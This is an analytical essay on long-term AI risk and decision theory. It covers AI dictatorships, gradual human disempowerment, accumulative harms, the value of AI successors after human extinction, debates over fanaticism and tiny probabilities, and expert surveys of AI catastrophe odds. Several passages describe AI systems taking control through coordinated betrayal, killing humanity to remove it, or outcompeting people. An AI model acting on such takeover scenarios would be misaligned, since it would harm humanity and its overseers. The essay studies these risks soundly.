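A regime can also be stable by historical standards and still be very far from permanent. One with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year would last 10,000 years on average, longer than any state has, but that is 0.001% of a billion-year future. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime's chance of falling each year would have to be no more than about seven in ten billion.

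People might also resist before lock-in was complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which technology advances and society merely adapts. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements to change the path of AI before it reaches its most advanced form. He calls a sudden break in society caused by the mere expectation of such AI a "social singularity". He mainly criticises accounts of slow decline, but his point also applies to coups, since people who expect one can prepare for it. But preparation might also start the conflict they fear, or give a government an excuse for emergency powers.

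The historical record is weaker evidence than it appears, because every regime in it depended on mortal leaders and human staff. Advocates of the lock-in hypothesis expect AI to remove those weaknesses. But they have no example of AI doing this, and plans to prevent every future surprise usually fail.

E matters even if neither side is certain whether it would be permanent. Suppose a worldwide AI dictatorship had a 90% chance of falling within 1,000 years without lasting damage, and a 10% chance of never falling. If the future were worthless for as long as the dictatorship lasted, the expected loss would be about 10% of a very long future, ten times that of a catastrophe with a 1% chance of permanent collapse. To rank such a regime below D, a sceptic would have to think it less likely to be permanent than the chance that D's survivors never recover, which is plausibly several percent.

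### Losing power without a takeover

The AI systems in case F might take control in a single coordinated betrayal. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, "gradual disempowerment," that requires no betrayal, no sudden jump in capability and no AI system that disobeys its instructions.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. About 60% of American economic output goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Harmful ideologies have limits too, because one that ruins its followers usually disappears with them.

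If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments need people less. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps humans in command may fall behind its rivals. Governments might then live on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. People would still have the vote, but the state would have less reason to respect it.

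Kulveit and colleagues think that when healthy institutions try to correct unhealthy ones, they often move the problem elsewhere. If workers lose their wages, for example, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens then depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes, so they keep their income only as long as the state chooses to pay it. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their wealth to influence voters and officials.

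The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may grow richer, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The mild version could also be permanent. People alive today would be no worse off, but humanity would lose the ability to direct its own future.

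The loss would be hard to reverse because people would also lose the means of reversing it. A strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a revolt has little chance against an automated army. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the result "effectively irreversible" and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition or conflict. He overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and organise, though their answer is brief. Opposition works best while the economy still needs human workers. But in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as AI spreads and then collapse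 before automation is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to object while wages were rising, which is also when they would have the most power to do so.

### When everyday harms become irreversible

Case A, fraud and discrimination, usually ranks low on permanence because victims can receive compensation and regulators can change the rules. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes this way of separating social harms from existential ones. The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, is that an existential catastrophe would be a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

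The disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyber-attacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses. Each makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who no longer trust news or official records may ignore a true warning about an attack on the power grid. The final shock could be modest, and might have done little damage to a healthier society.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, ends with institutions that may work very efficiently but no longer for people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats both as gradual loss of control. Because no single system causes the harm, the paper places much of the remedy outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people can still meet their needs.

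Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies. She suggests that finding it would take formal risk assessment, historical precedents, the views of varied experts and regular monitoring. A simple model illustrates why it could help to monitor the repair of damage as well as new harms. Suppose new AI harms add 10 units of damage to public institutions each year, and courts, journalists and regulators repair 20% of the total. The total settles where additions equal repairs, at 10/0.2, or 50 units. If the share repaired falls to 15%, the total rises towards 10/0.15, or about 67. If institutions stop working once damage passes 60, society would then cross the threshold even though new harms had not increased.

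In this model, harms become irreversible when they destroy people's ability to repair them. A thousand cases of bank fraud leave that ability intact, but fraud that made courts unable to trust any recording would damage it directly, as would surveillance that stopped journalists from finding sources. Assessing whether case A threatens the long-run future therefore requires checking whether victims still win in court and governments still lose elections, as well as counting the victims. Kulveit and colleagues propose related measures, including AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

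The accumulative hypothesis has the same weakness as gradual disempowerment, because institutions can also grow stronger in response to harm. Waves of fraud, for example, have often led to better safeguards. The hypothesis shows that A could have permanent effects, but nobody has yet shown that today's harms are accumulating faster than people repair them.

### What would remain after extinction

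What followed human extinction would depend on whether an asteroid or an AI caused it. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk by what happens to "humanity", partly because most of the literature does, so both would count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's broader definition allows for valuable AI successors.

Whether human extinction caused by AI is worse than extinction caused by an asteroid depends on the expected value of what follows each. Suppose the future humanity would have had is worth 1 and a universe without value is worth 0. After an asteroid, suppose there is a 10% chance that another intelligent species evolves and creates a future half as good as humanity's, which gives an expected value of 0.05. After an AI catastrophe, suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI successors create a future half as good, a 5% chance that they create one full of suffering, worth −1, and that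 they otherwise create nothing of value. The expected value is then 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the two catastrophes are equally bad. Extinction by AI would be less bad if the chance of the future full of suffering were 2%, and worse if it were 8%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The most important unknown is whether AI systems can have experiences. If they cannot, most theories would value their future only for any conscious beings they later created, a possibility Greaves raises. If they can, it matters whether their lives go well, because a civilisation of conscious workers in constant distress would be worse than an empty planet.

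The successors' goals matter as well. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost everything to calculations no human could understand, for purposes no human cares about. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might not mind this if the calculations involved a great deal of it. Someone who values friendship, art or knowledge would want to know whether the successors had anything like them. People who care specifically about human traditions may see no consolation in any successor, just as people whose nation was destroyed would not be consoled by their conquerors' happiness.

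How AI systems replaced humanity would also be evidence about their values. A system that killed eight billion people to get them out of its way would have shown that it gives little or no weight to beings with lives of their own, and it may treat the minds it creates the same way. Successors that people chose after long reflection would be more likely to carry on something people value. The AI version of G therefore deserves a lower estimate than AI successors in general would.

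An AI might also keep some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. Forethought still counts this as an existential catastrophe if the future then has almost no value. By that standard, keeping a few thousand humans alive in a reserve would change the outcome from G to F but make it only slightly better.

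## Should tiny probabilities of vast losses dominate

Tarsney imagines a donor who could either save hundreds of lives with vitamin A or buy a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Anyone who prefers the tiny chance must think a large enough potential loss can justify acting on almost any probability, however low. Philosophers have argued about this since Blaise Pascal, who thought even a small chance of heaven was worth more than any earthly reward.

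### What fanaticism claims

The philosopher Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a precise definition for gains. Take any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v. Fanaticism holds that there is some finite value V for which

a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

In the version for losses, for any ε and any finite loss v, there is some finite loss V so large that people should accept v for certain to avoid a chance ε of V.

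The definition doesn't specify how large V must be. For someone who maximises expected value, it must exceed v/ε. If the sure loss v is case B, a year's 500,000 deaths from malaria, and ε is one in a trillion, V must exceed 5 × 10^17 lives. That person would remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction rather than prevent the malaria deaths if the future holds 10^32 lives, but not if it holds 10^16.

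Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be, but rejecting the theory is not enough to avoid fanaticism. A cautious person might demand a prize 1,000 times larger than the v/ε that expected value theory requires and still be a fanatic in this sense.

### The mugger and the coin

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more than it contains. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer, eventually claiming he can use magic to give Pascal an enormous amount of happy life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. An offer of 10 quadrillion happy days is then worth 10 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over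 the wallet.

The mugger offers no evidence and persuades Pascal by promising a large enough reward. Pascal could protect himself by believing larger promises proportionally less, so that a reward ten times as large was at least ten times less credible. This is sensible when a stranger offers no evidence, but the laws of probability don't require it in every case.

The St Petersburg game, which is three centuries old, involves no deception. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is

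(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

which is infinite, although the player has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000. Almost all the expected value comes from wins that no casino could pay. If the casino had only $1,048,576, the game would be worth $21.

The traditional answer is that money matters less to people the more of it they have. If the satisfaction from a prize is proportional to its logarithm, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But if the game saves lives instead of paying dollars, this answer doesn't help someone who thinks every life counts equally. Each possible result would save a finite number of lives, yet the game would be worth more than any of them.

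### A chain of attractive trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine somebody on their deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years that is slightly less likely to work. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and they die that night.

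Larger steps produce the same result sooner. Suppose a programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, and each trade multiplies the number of lives it would save by ten but cuts its chance of success by 1% of the current level.

| Trades | Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 10^13 | 90% |
| 100 | 10^103 | 37% |
| 500 | 10^503 | 0.66% |
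| 1,000 | 10^1003 | 0.004% |

Each trade looks like an improvement because it offers ten times as many lives for a barely noticeable increase in risk. But together, the trades exchange the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving anyone.

No real programme could save 10^1003 lives. If the limit is Bostrom's estimate of 10^52, only 49 tenfold trades are possible, and the chance of success after them is still 61%. But the puzzle remains for anyone who would accept smaller increases. Someone who would give up 1% of the chance of success for 10% more lives would reach 10^52 after 1,184 trades, with about one chance in 150,000 of success.

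Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities against large payoffs must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, a gamble with a tiny chance of success is better than a sure thing if the payoff is large enough, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. If a theory is not timid, we can start with a sure thing and repeatedly lower the probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to compensate, until the chance of success is as small as we like. If betterness is also transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

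A timid theory has to reject some trades that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new machine would save 10,000 if the ticket wins, except that one time in 100 it misfires and saves 999. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if it misfires. Each change almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and it saves nobody if it misfires. Under a timid theory, this may be no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

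Reckless theories lead to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. They imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who must choose between building a utopia and researching how to create infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue until they were certain it could not succeed. Reckless people today might behave fairly normally, because helping civilisation survive is probably the best way to reach infinite value if anyone ever can. But their reasons would be odd. Their main reason not to smoke, for example, would be the chance of living until somebody discovered how to give people infinite value.

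Giving up transitivity lets someone approve of all 1,000 trades and still prefer the sure 1,000 lives to the final gamble. But this person would give up a little to swap the final gamble for the sure 1,000 lives, and could then repeat the trades, losing a little each round. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option, but they think it reasonable to take it more seriously given how bad the others are.

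Uncertainty about which moral theory is true makes timidity harder to maintain. Many philosophers think that someone with this uncertainty should weigh the theories by a kind of expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that the combined utility is then a weighted sum, such as 0.99 times that of a timid theory plus 0.01 times that of a reckless one. Although the timid theory's utility has an upper limit, the reckless theory's does not, so the sum has no limit and the person must act recklessly. This may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty in some other way.

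### Why ancient Egypt might matter

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, though he finds it counterintuitive. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computers made of an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better. He distrusts the intuition that favors the bednets, partly because people in experiments often treat even a 1% risk as if it were zero.

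Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger results than accepting it. Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some large number of people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no number would make the same chance better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If we multiply both numbers of people in the first comparison by 1,000, the sure option saves 1,000 people, so the gamble is no longer better, even though the proportions haven't changed. Wilkinson finds this incoherent if each life adds the same value.

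An opponent could avoid that result by saying that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure benefit, however small. But then there must be two arbitrarily close probabilities, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, where an astronomical number of lives at the lower probability is no better than a tiny benefit at the higher one.

The Egyptian objection comes from population ethics. On some theories, a world is better the higher its average well-being. If so, whether it is good to have a child now depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a similar problem.

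Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by using a utility function such as x/(x + 1,000), which approaches a ceiling of 1 as x, the total value in all of history, grows. One option adds 200 units of value for certain, and the other has a 10% chance of adding a million. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows how much each option adds to expected utility.

| Value already in the past | 200 units for certain | 10% chance of a million |
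|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0090 |

The sure option is better if the past contained nothing of value, but the gamble is better if the past contained 10,000 units. The person would therefore have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding, although neither option can affect their lives.

Opponents could require that adding the same amount of past value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Wilkinson shows that they then face a different problem, which comes from uncertainty about how much value the past contained. If a person's uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both options can make the gamble stochastically dominant. The gamble is then at least as likely as the sure option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Under nearly every decision theory, a person should choose a dominant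 option.

To show how odd this is, Wilkinson imagines that archaeologists could discover exactly how much value there was in another ancient society, the Indus Valley civilisation. Before the dig, the opponent must say that the gamble is better than the sure thing, but would then say that it is no better whatever figure the archaeologists found. It seems irrational to hold a view while knowing that any possible discovery would make one abandon it.

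Tarsney, who rejects fanaticism, thinks the most compelling argument for it concerns fairness to individuals. Imagine 1,000 groups of a million possible people. One option is certain to create exactly one group, chosen at random. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating all the groups and otherwise creates nobody. Under either option, each possible person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If only individuals' prospects matter, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion good lives is as good as a million for certain. The same reasoning works for any probability, however small, and the gamble becomes the better option if it could create a few more people.

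Tarsney replies with a different case, in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years and there is time to build only one starship. Two engine designs are equally likely to work, each depending on a different theory of physics. One theory implies that the universe holds millions of other civilisations, and the other that humanity is almost certainly alone. The choice of engine doesn't change anyone's chance of survival, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the one that works if humanity is alone, because this makes a lifeless universe much less likely.

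Anyone who agrees must admit that distant civilisations can affect what people should do, even when nobody can affect those civilisations. This somewhat weakens Wilkinson's objection about Egypt, since the total value of the world might matter in the same way. The objection about the Indus Valley is harder to dismiss.

### Choosing what is sure to be worse

Fanatics have a very similar problem. Fanaticism alone implies a sequence of better and better outcomes in which a 1/2 chance of the first is better than some starting point for certain, a 1/4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, and so on. A coin game that offers all these outcomes with those chances is then better than getting any one of them for certain. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this conflicts with the very plausible principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible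 result of the other. If two separate but identical games of this kind are played, each is better than every result of the other, so the principle implies that each game is better than the other, which is impossible.

Tarsney turns this into a practical trap. In this version, the prizes are lives saved, and the agent maximises the expected number of lives saved. The blue games use one coin and the green game uses another.

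| First tails | Green game | Modest blue game | Generous blue game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Flip 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Flip 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Flip 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The agent chooses between a generous and a modest blue game. If she takes the generous one, she will see its result and can then swap it for the green game. She will swap, because any result is finite and the green game still has infinite expected value. She knows this beforehand, so for her, choosing the generous game amounts to choosing the green one. She prefers the modest game to the green one, so she takes it. However the blue coin lands, she saves exactly half as many people as she would have by choosing the generous game and refusing to swap.

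A fanatic might decide in advance to refuse the swap and stick to that plan. But once the coin has landed, she thinks the green game is better, and it is unclear why her earlier decision should bind her. Or she might say that no real game can have infinitely many possible prizes. That would avoid the problem, but her thesis already relies on prizes of unlimited size, and it would be strange if each were possible but they could never appear together in one gamble. She can also accept the result as an unwelcome consequence of reasoning about infinities. Whichever reply she chooses, Wilkinson can no longer claim that only his opponents hold views they know any discovery would overturn.

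### Ceilings and thresholds

The most orthodox solution is bounded utility. A decision-maker still weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, but utility approaches a ceiling as outcomes get better and a floor as they get worse. Pascal's mugger therefore cannot keep raising the stakes by promising or threatening more. The bound applies only to the utilities used in the decision, so the actual value of the world may still have no limit.

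People with bounded utility become extremely cautious near the upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the bound, these people prefer the first bet because avoiding the extra second of misery matters more to them than gaining the extra happy years.

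A rule that caps how bad losses can be recommends very risky gambles when losses are near the cap. Suppose the badness of losing x lives is x/(x + 10^10), so it never reaches 1. Losing a trillion lives for certain has a badness of 0.990. A gamble with a 98% chance of losing 10^52 lives and a 2% chance of losing none has an expected badness of 0.980. The rule therefore recommends the gamble, although it will almost certainly lose 10^40 times as many lives. For someone worried about vast losses, this is a worse defect than too much caution about gains.

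Bounding utility doesn't always stop unlikely possibilities from dominating a decision. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that past generations also lived well. If the historians are right, utility is already so close to its upper bound that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. Helping just a few people would add much more if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible but has been covered up. The utopians might therefore choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

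Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for rare successes to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so long shots will succeed if people take enough of them. This is plausible for a chance of one in a million, but humanity will never have enough separate attempts at a chance of one in 10^100.

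Simple versions of the rule fail because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. A pandemic like case C might kill 100,000,000 people, or 100,000,001, or any of millions of nearby numbers. Each exact toll could fall below the threshold even if some such pandemic were likely. Small risks can also add up. If 10,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of starting case C, and each ignores its own risk, the combined risk is about 1%, which amounts to a million expected deaths.

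The philosopher Petra Kosonen has objected that ignoring improbable outcomes can also lead someone to choose an option that is worse in one possible case and no better in any other. If that case is too improbable to count, the rule treats the two options as equal.

Tail discounting avoids the problem of detailed descriptions. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, up to a total probability such as one in 100,000 per end. All the versions of case C lie close together in the ranking, so tail discounting counts them together. The ignored outcomes can still break ties, which answers the objection about options that are worse in one case.

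The threshold is still a problem. Beckstead and Thomas point out that saving 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than saving one person with a probability just above it. Yet the agent should still give up any certain benefit, however large, for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize. Someone who finds it reckless to bet everything on a 1 in 100,000 chance is unlikely to accept the bet at slightly better odds.

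Kosonen also argues that tail discounting lets other people exploit an agent. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100 billion. If the choice arises, she will gamble, because 1 in 10,000 is above her threshold. Beforehand, the overall chance that the gamble succeeds is only 1 in 10 million, so she ignores it and wants to save the 1,000. She would therefore pay somebody to remove the gamble in advance, even though she could decline it later for free.

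### Small changes to ordinary probabilities

In most decisions about existential risk, a donor moves a minute amount of probability from extinction to survival, rather than choosing between certainty and a tiny chance. Extinction and survival may each have a probability of at least several percent whatever the donor does. Tarsney compares this to voting, where a candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without someone's vote and very slightly more with it.

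Bounded utility and tail discounting are much less effective here. Suppose that survival brings 10^16 good lives and extinction brings none, and that the alternative to reducing the risk is a sure benefit worth 1,000 lives. Suppose also that bounded utility is x/(x + 10^12), where x is the number of good lives, and that tail discounting ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each end. The table shows roughly how much the risk must fall for the reduction to be better than the sure benefit under each rule.

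| Present risk of extinction | Expected value | Bounded utility | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a quadrillion | No reduction is enough |

Tail discounting gives the same answer as expected value unless the risk itself is below the threshold. A 10% risk of extinction is far from the extreme end of the ranking, so every change to that risk counts in full.

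When the risk of extinction is 10%, it takes a larger reduction to justify giving up 1,000 lives under bounded utility than under expected value, but one in 10 billion is still enough. When the risk is one in a million, the reduction needed is 100 times smaller than under expected value. This is because humanity will almost certainly survive, so the 1,000 lives will almost certainly be added to a world so close to the utility ceiling that they hardly count, while the difference between survival and extinction still covers nearly the whole scale.

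One could respond to such cases with a rule that a large enough sure benefit is always better than a small enough shift in probability. Tarsney shows that under this rule, a series of improvements can lead back to the starting point. Suppose the rule says that saving 1,000 lives for certain is always better than moving 1% of probability from any outcome to a better one. A lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, each of which would save 100,000 people. It is then changed so that every ticket saves 1,000 more, but ticket 1 also saves 100,000 fewer. Under the rule this is an improvement, because every ticket has gained 1,000 lives and only 1% of the probability has moved to a worse outcome. The same change is then made for each of the other tickets in turn. By the end, every ticket has gained 1,000 lives 100 times and lost 100,000 once, so after 100 supposed improvements the lottery is the same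 as it was at the start.

If the rule applied only to shifts of one in a billion, the circle would take a billion steps, so nobody could exploit it in practice, but the preferences would still be inconsistent. Anyone who rejects every large sacrifice for a tiny change in the risk of extinction therefore has to accept circular preferences or deny that a world can always be made at least slightly better.

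### How much rationality permits

Tarsney concludes that neither side can show that its attitude is the only rational one. The coin games rule out complete fanaticism, and the circular lottery rules out always putting a sure benefit ahead of small shifts in probability. Between these limits, he would let people choose any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes above worse ones. If the bound is high enough, they would act like expected-value maximisers in almost any realistic choice. If it is low, they would usually prefer safe options.

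Tarsney also allows people to have no settled preference. Someone working through the chain of 1,000 trades could accept the early ones, refuse to end up with the last, and have no fixed view about where to stop. The usual worry is that others could exploit such a person. Suppose she has no preference between a malaria programme and a long shot at preventing extinction. She could give up the malaria programme for the long shot, then swap the long shot for a slightly smaller malaria programme, and end up with less than she started with. Tarsney answers that a rational plan excludes that sequence. Once she has given up the original programme, she must refuse the smaller one, though she could have chosen it over the long shot if she had never had the original.

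The strongest objection to this view is that it leaves too much open. Two foundations could agree on every fact and on the value of every outcome, yet one could spend everything on case B and the other on a minute reduction in the risk of case G, and neither would be making a mistake. A government choosing a single budget needs more guidance. The answer may depend on the height of the ceiling, and the theory leaves open how high it should be.

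Tarsney replies that the freedom is smaller in practice, because uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. He accepts that this argument fails when the change in probability is small enough relative to the sacrifice it requires. For example, a person might at any moment unknowingly carry a new disease that could end humanity. If survival is worth 10^52 lives, maximizing expected value could require her to wear protective equipment to work every day and never enter a restaurant. Under Tarsney's view, she may either live normally or take all of these precautions.

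## How likely permanent loss from AI is, and what action can change

Hardly anyone is carrying a disease that could end humanity, but many people think AI has a sizeable chance of causing a permanent loss. Even so, one donor's chance of preventing that loss is minute. Whether an effort is worthwhile depends on three different probabilities:

- r, the chance that AI causes a permanent loss this century
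- d, the chance that a particular effort prevents it
- q, the chance that a vast future follows if humanity avoids it

If the vast future holds V lives, the effort saves d × q × V future lives in expectation. An effort that removes a share f of the risk r has d = r × f, so for a given f, the expected number of lives saved rises in proportion to the risk.

Only d has to be tiny, since somebody could put r at 10% and q at 30% and still think a $1,000 donation has less than one chance in a billion of changing the outcome. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and concludes that risks at least that likely should not be treated as cases of Pascal's mugging. This argument works for r, but a single donor's d is usually far below one in a million.

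The EA Forum's *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes Kosonen's reply to d. In her example, an asteroid is approaching and people can launch many defences. Each one will probably make no difference, but together they will almost certainly stop it. If everybody ignored small chances of making a difference, nobody would launch anything. Kosonen concludes that people should consider what the whole group can achieve. She estimates, conservatively in her view, that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Her test does not justify acting on every small chance, since a million people who all paid Pascal's mugger would still have almost no chance of a reward. The test also gives less support to a donor who expects few others to contribute.

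### What people estimate

In 2020 Ord estimated about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, more than half of his one in six estimate for all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range forecasts. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

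Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Ord's total is 16 times the superforecasters'. The comparison is uneven because Ord also counts futures in which people survive under a permanent tyranny, while the tournament figures cover only extinction.

Later surveys differ in whom they asked and what they asked about. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth round of a regular expert panel. The table also includes a survey of people about to attend a 2026 summit on existential risk.

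| Date | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction | 38% to 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
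| May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress to 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| May–June 2026 | The same experts, assuming rapid progress | The same event | Median 10% |

People who attend a summit on existential risk are probably already worried about it, which helps explain their high figure. The 2026 panel's answers depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress raises the median estimate about fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and from 0.08% to 1% for 2030.

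The panel did not estimate the chance of permanent loss. Its threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, so D and G would count and C would not. E and F might kill too few people to count, although either could last forever. If a fifth of the catastrophes the panel had in mind were permanent, which is an invented figure, the 10% in the rapid scenario would become a 2% chance of permanent loss, plus whatever chance one gives to E and F. The panel's closest question to E was whether two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert puts the chance at roughly 25% if progress is rapid, but that outcome would still be very far from a permanent world dictatorship.

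Thresholds may also explain why another study's figures look so alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave each more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. FRI's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. Either the 272 experts had much smaller disasters in mind, or the two panels disagree enormously.

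Other sources give no probability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that experts disagree widely about whether people will lose control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. That could be because they think the risk is high or because they would tolerate only a small one.

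### Why the two sides stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why the tournament's participants had argued for months without agreeing. In April and May 2023, their concerned and sceptical groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

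The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that the sceptics largely doubted that the danger would come soon.

The groups also disagreed about who has the burden of proof, as Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) explains. A sceptic may want strong evidence before expecting humanity to die out, since it never has, while someone concerned about the prospect of machines more capable than people may want strong evidence that people can control them.

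Because the two groups start so far apart, new evidence may not bring their estimates closer, even if they interpret it the same way. Suppose both groups see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's odds by five, which raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.6% and the concerned group's from 20% to 56%. The gap between them grows from 20 to 55 percentage points.

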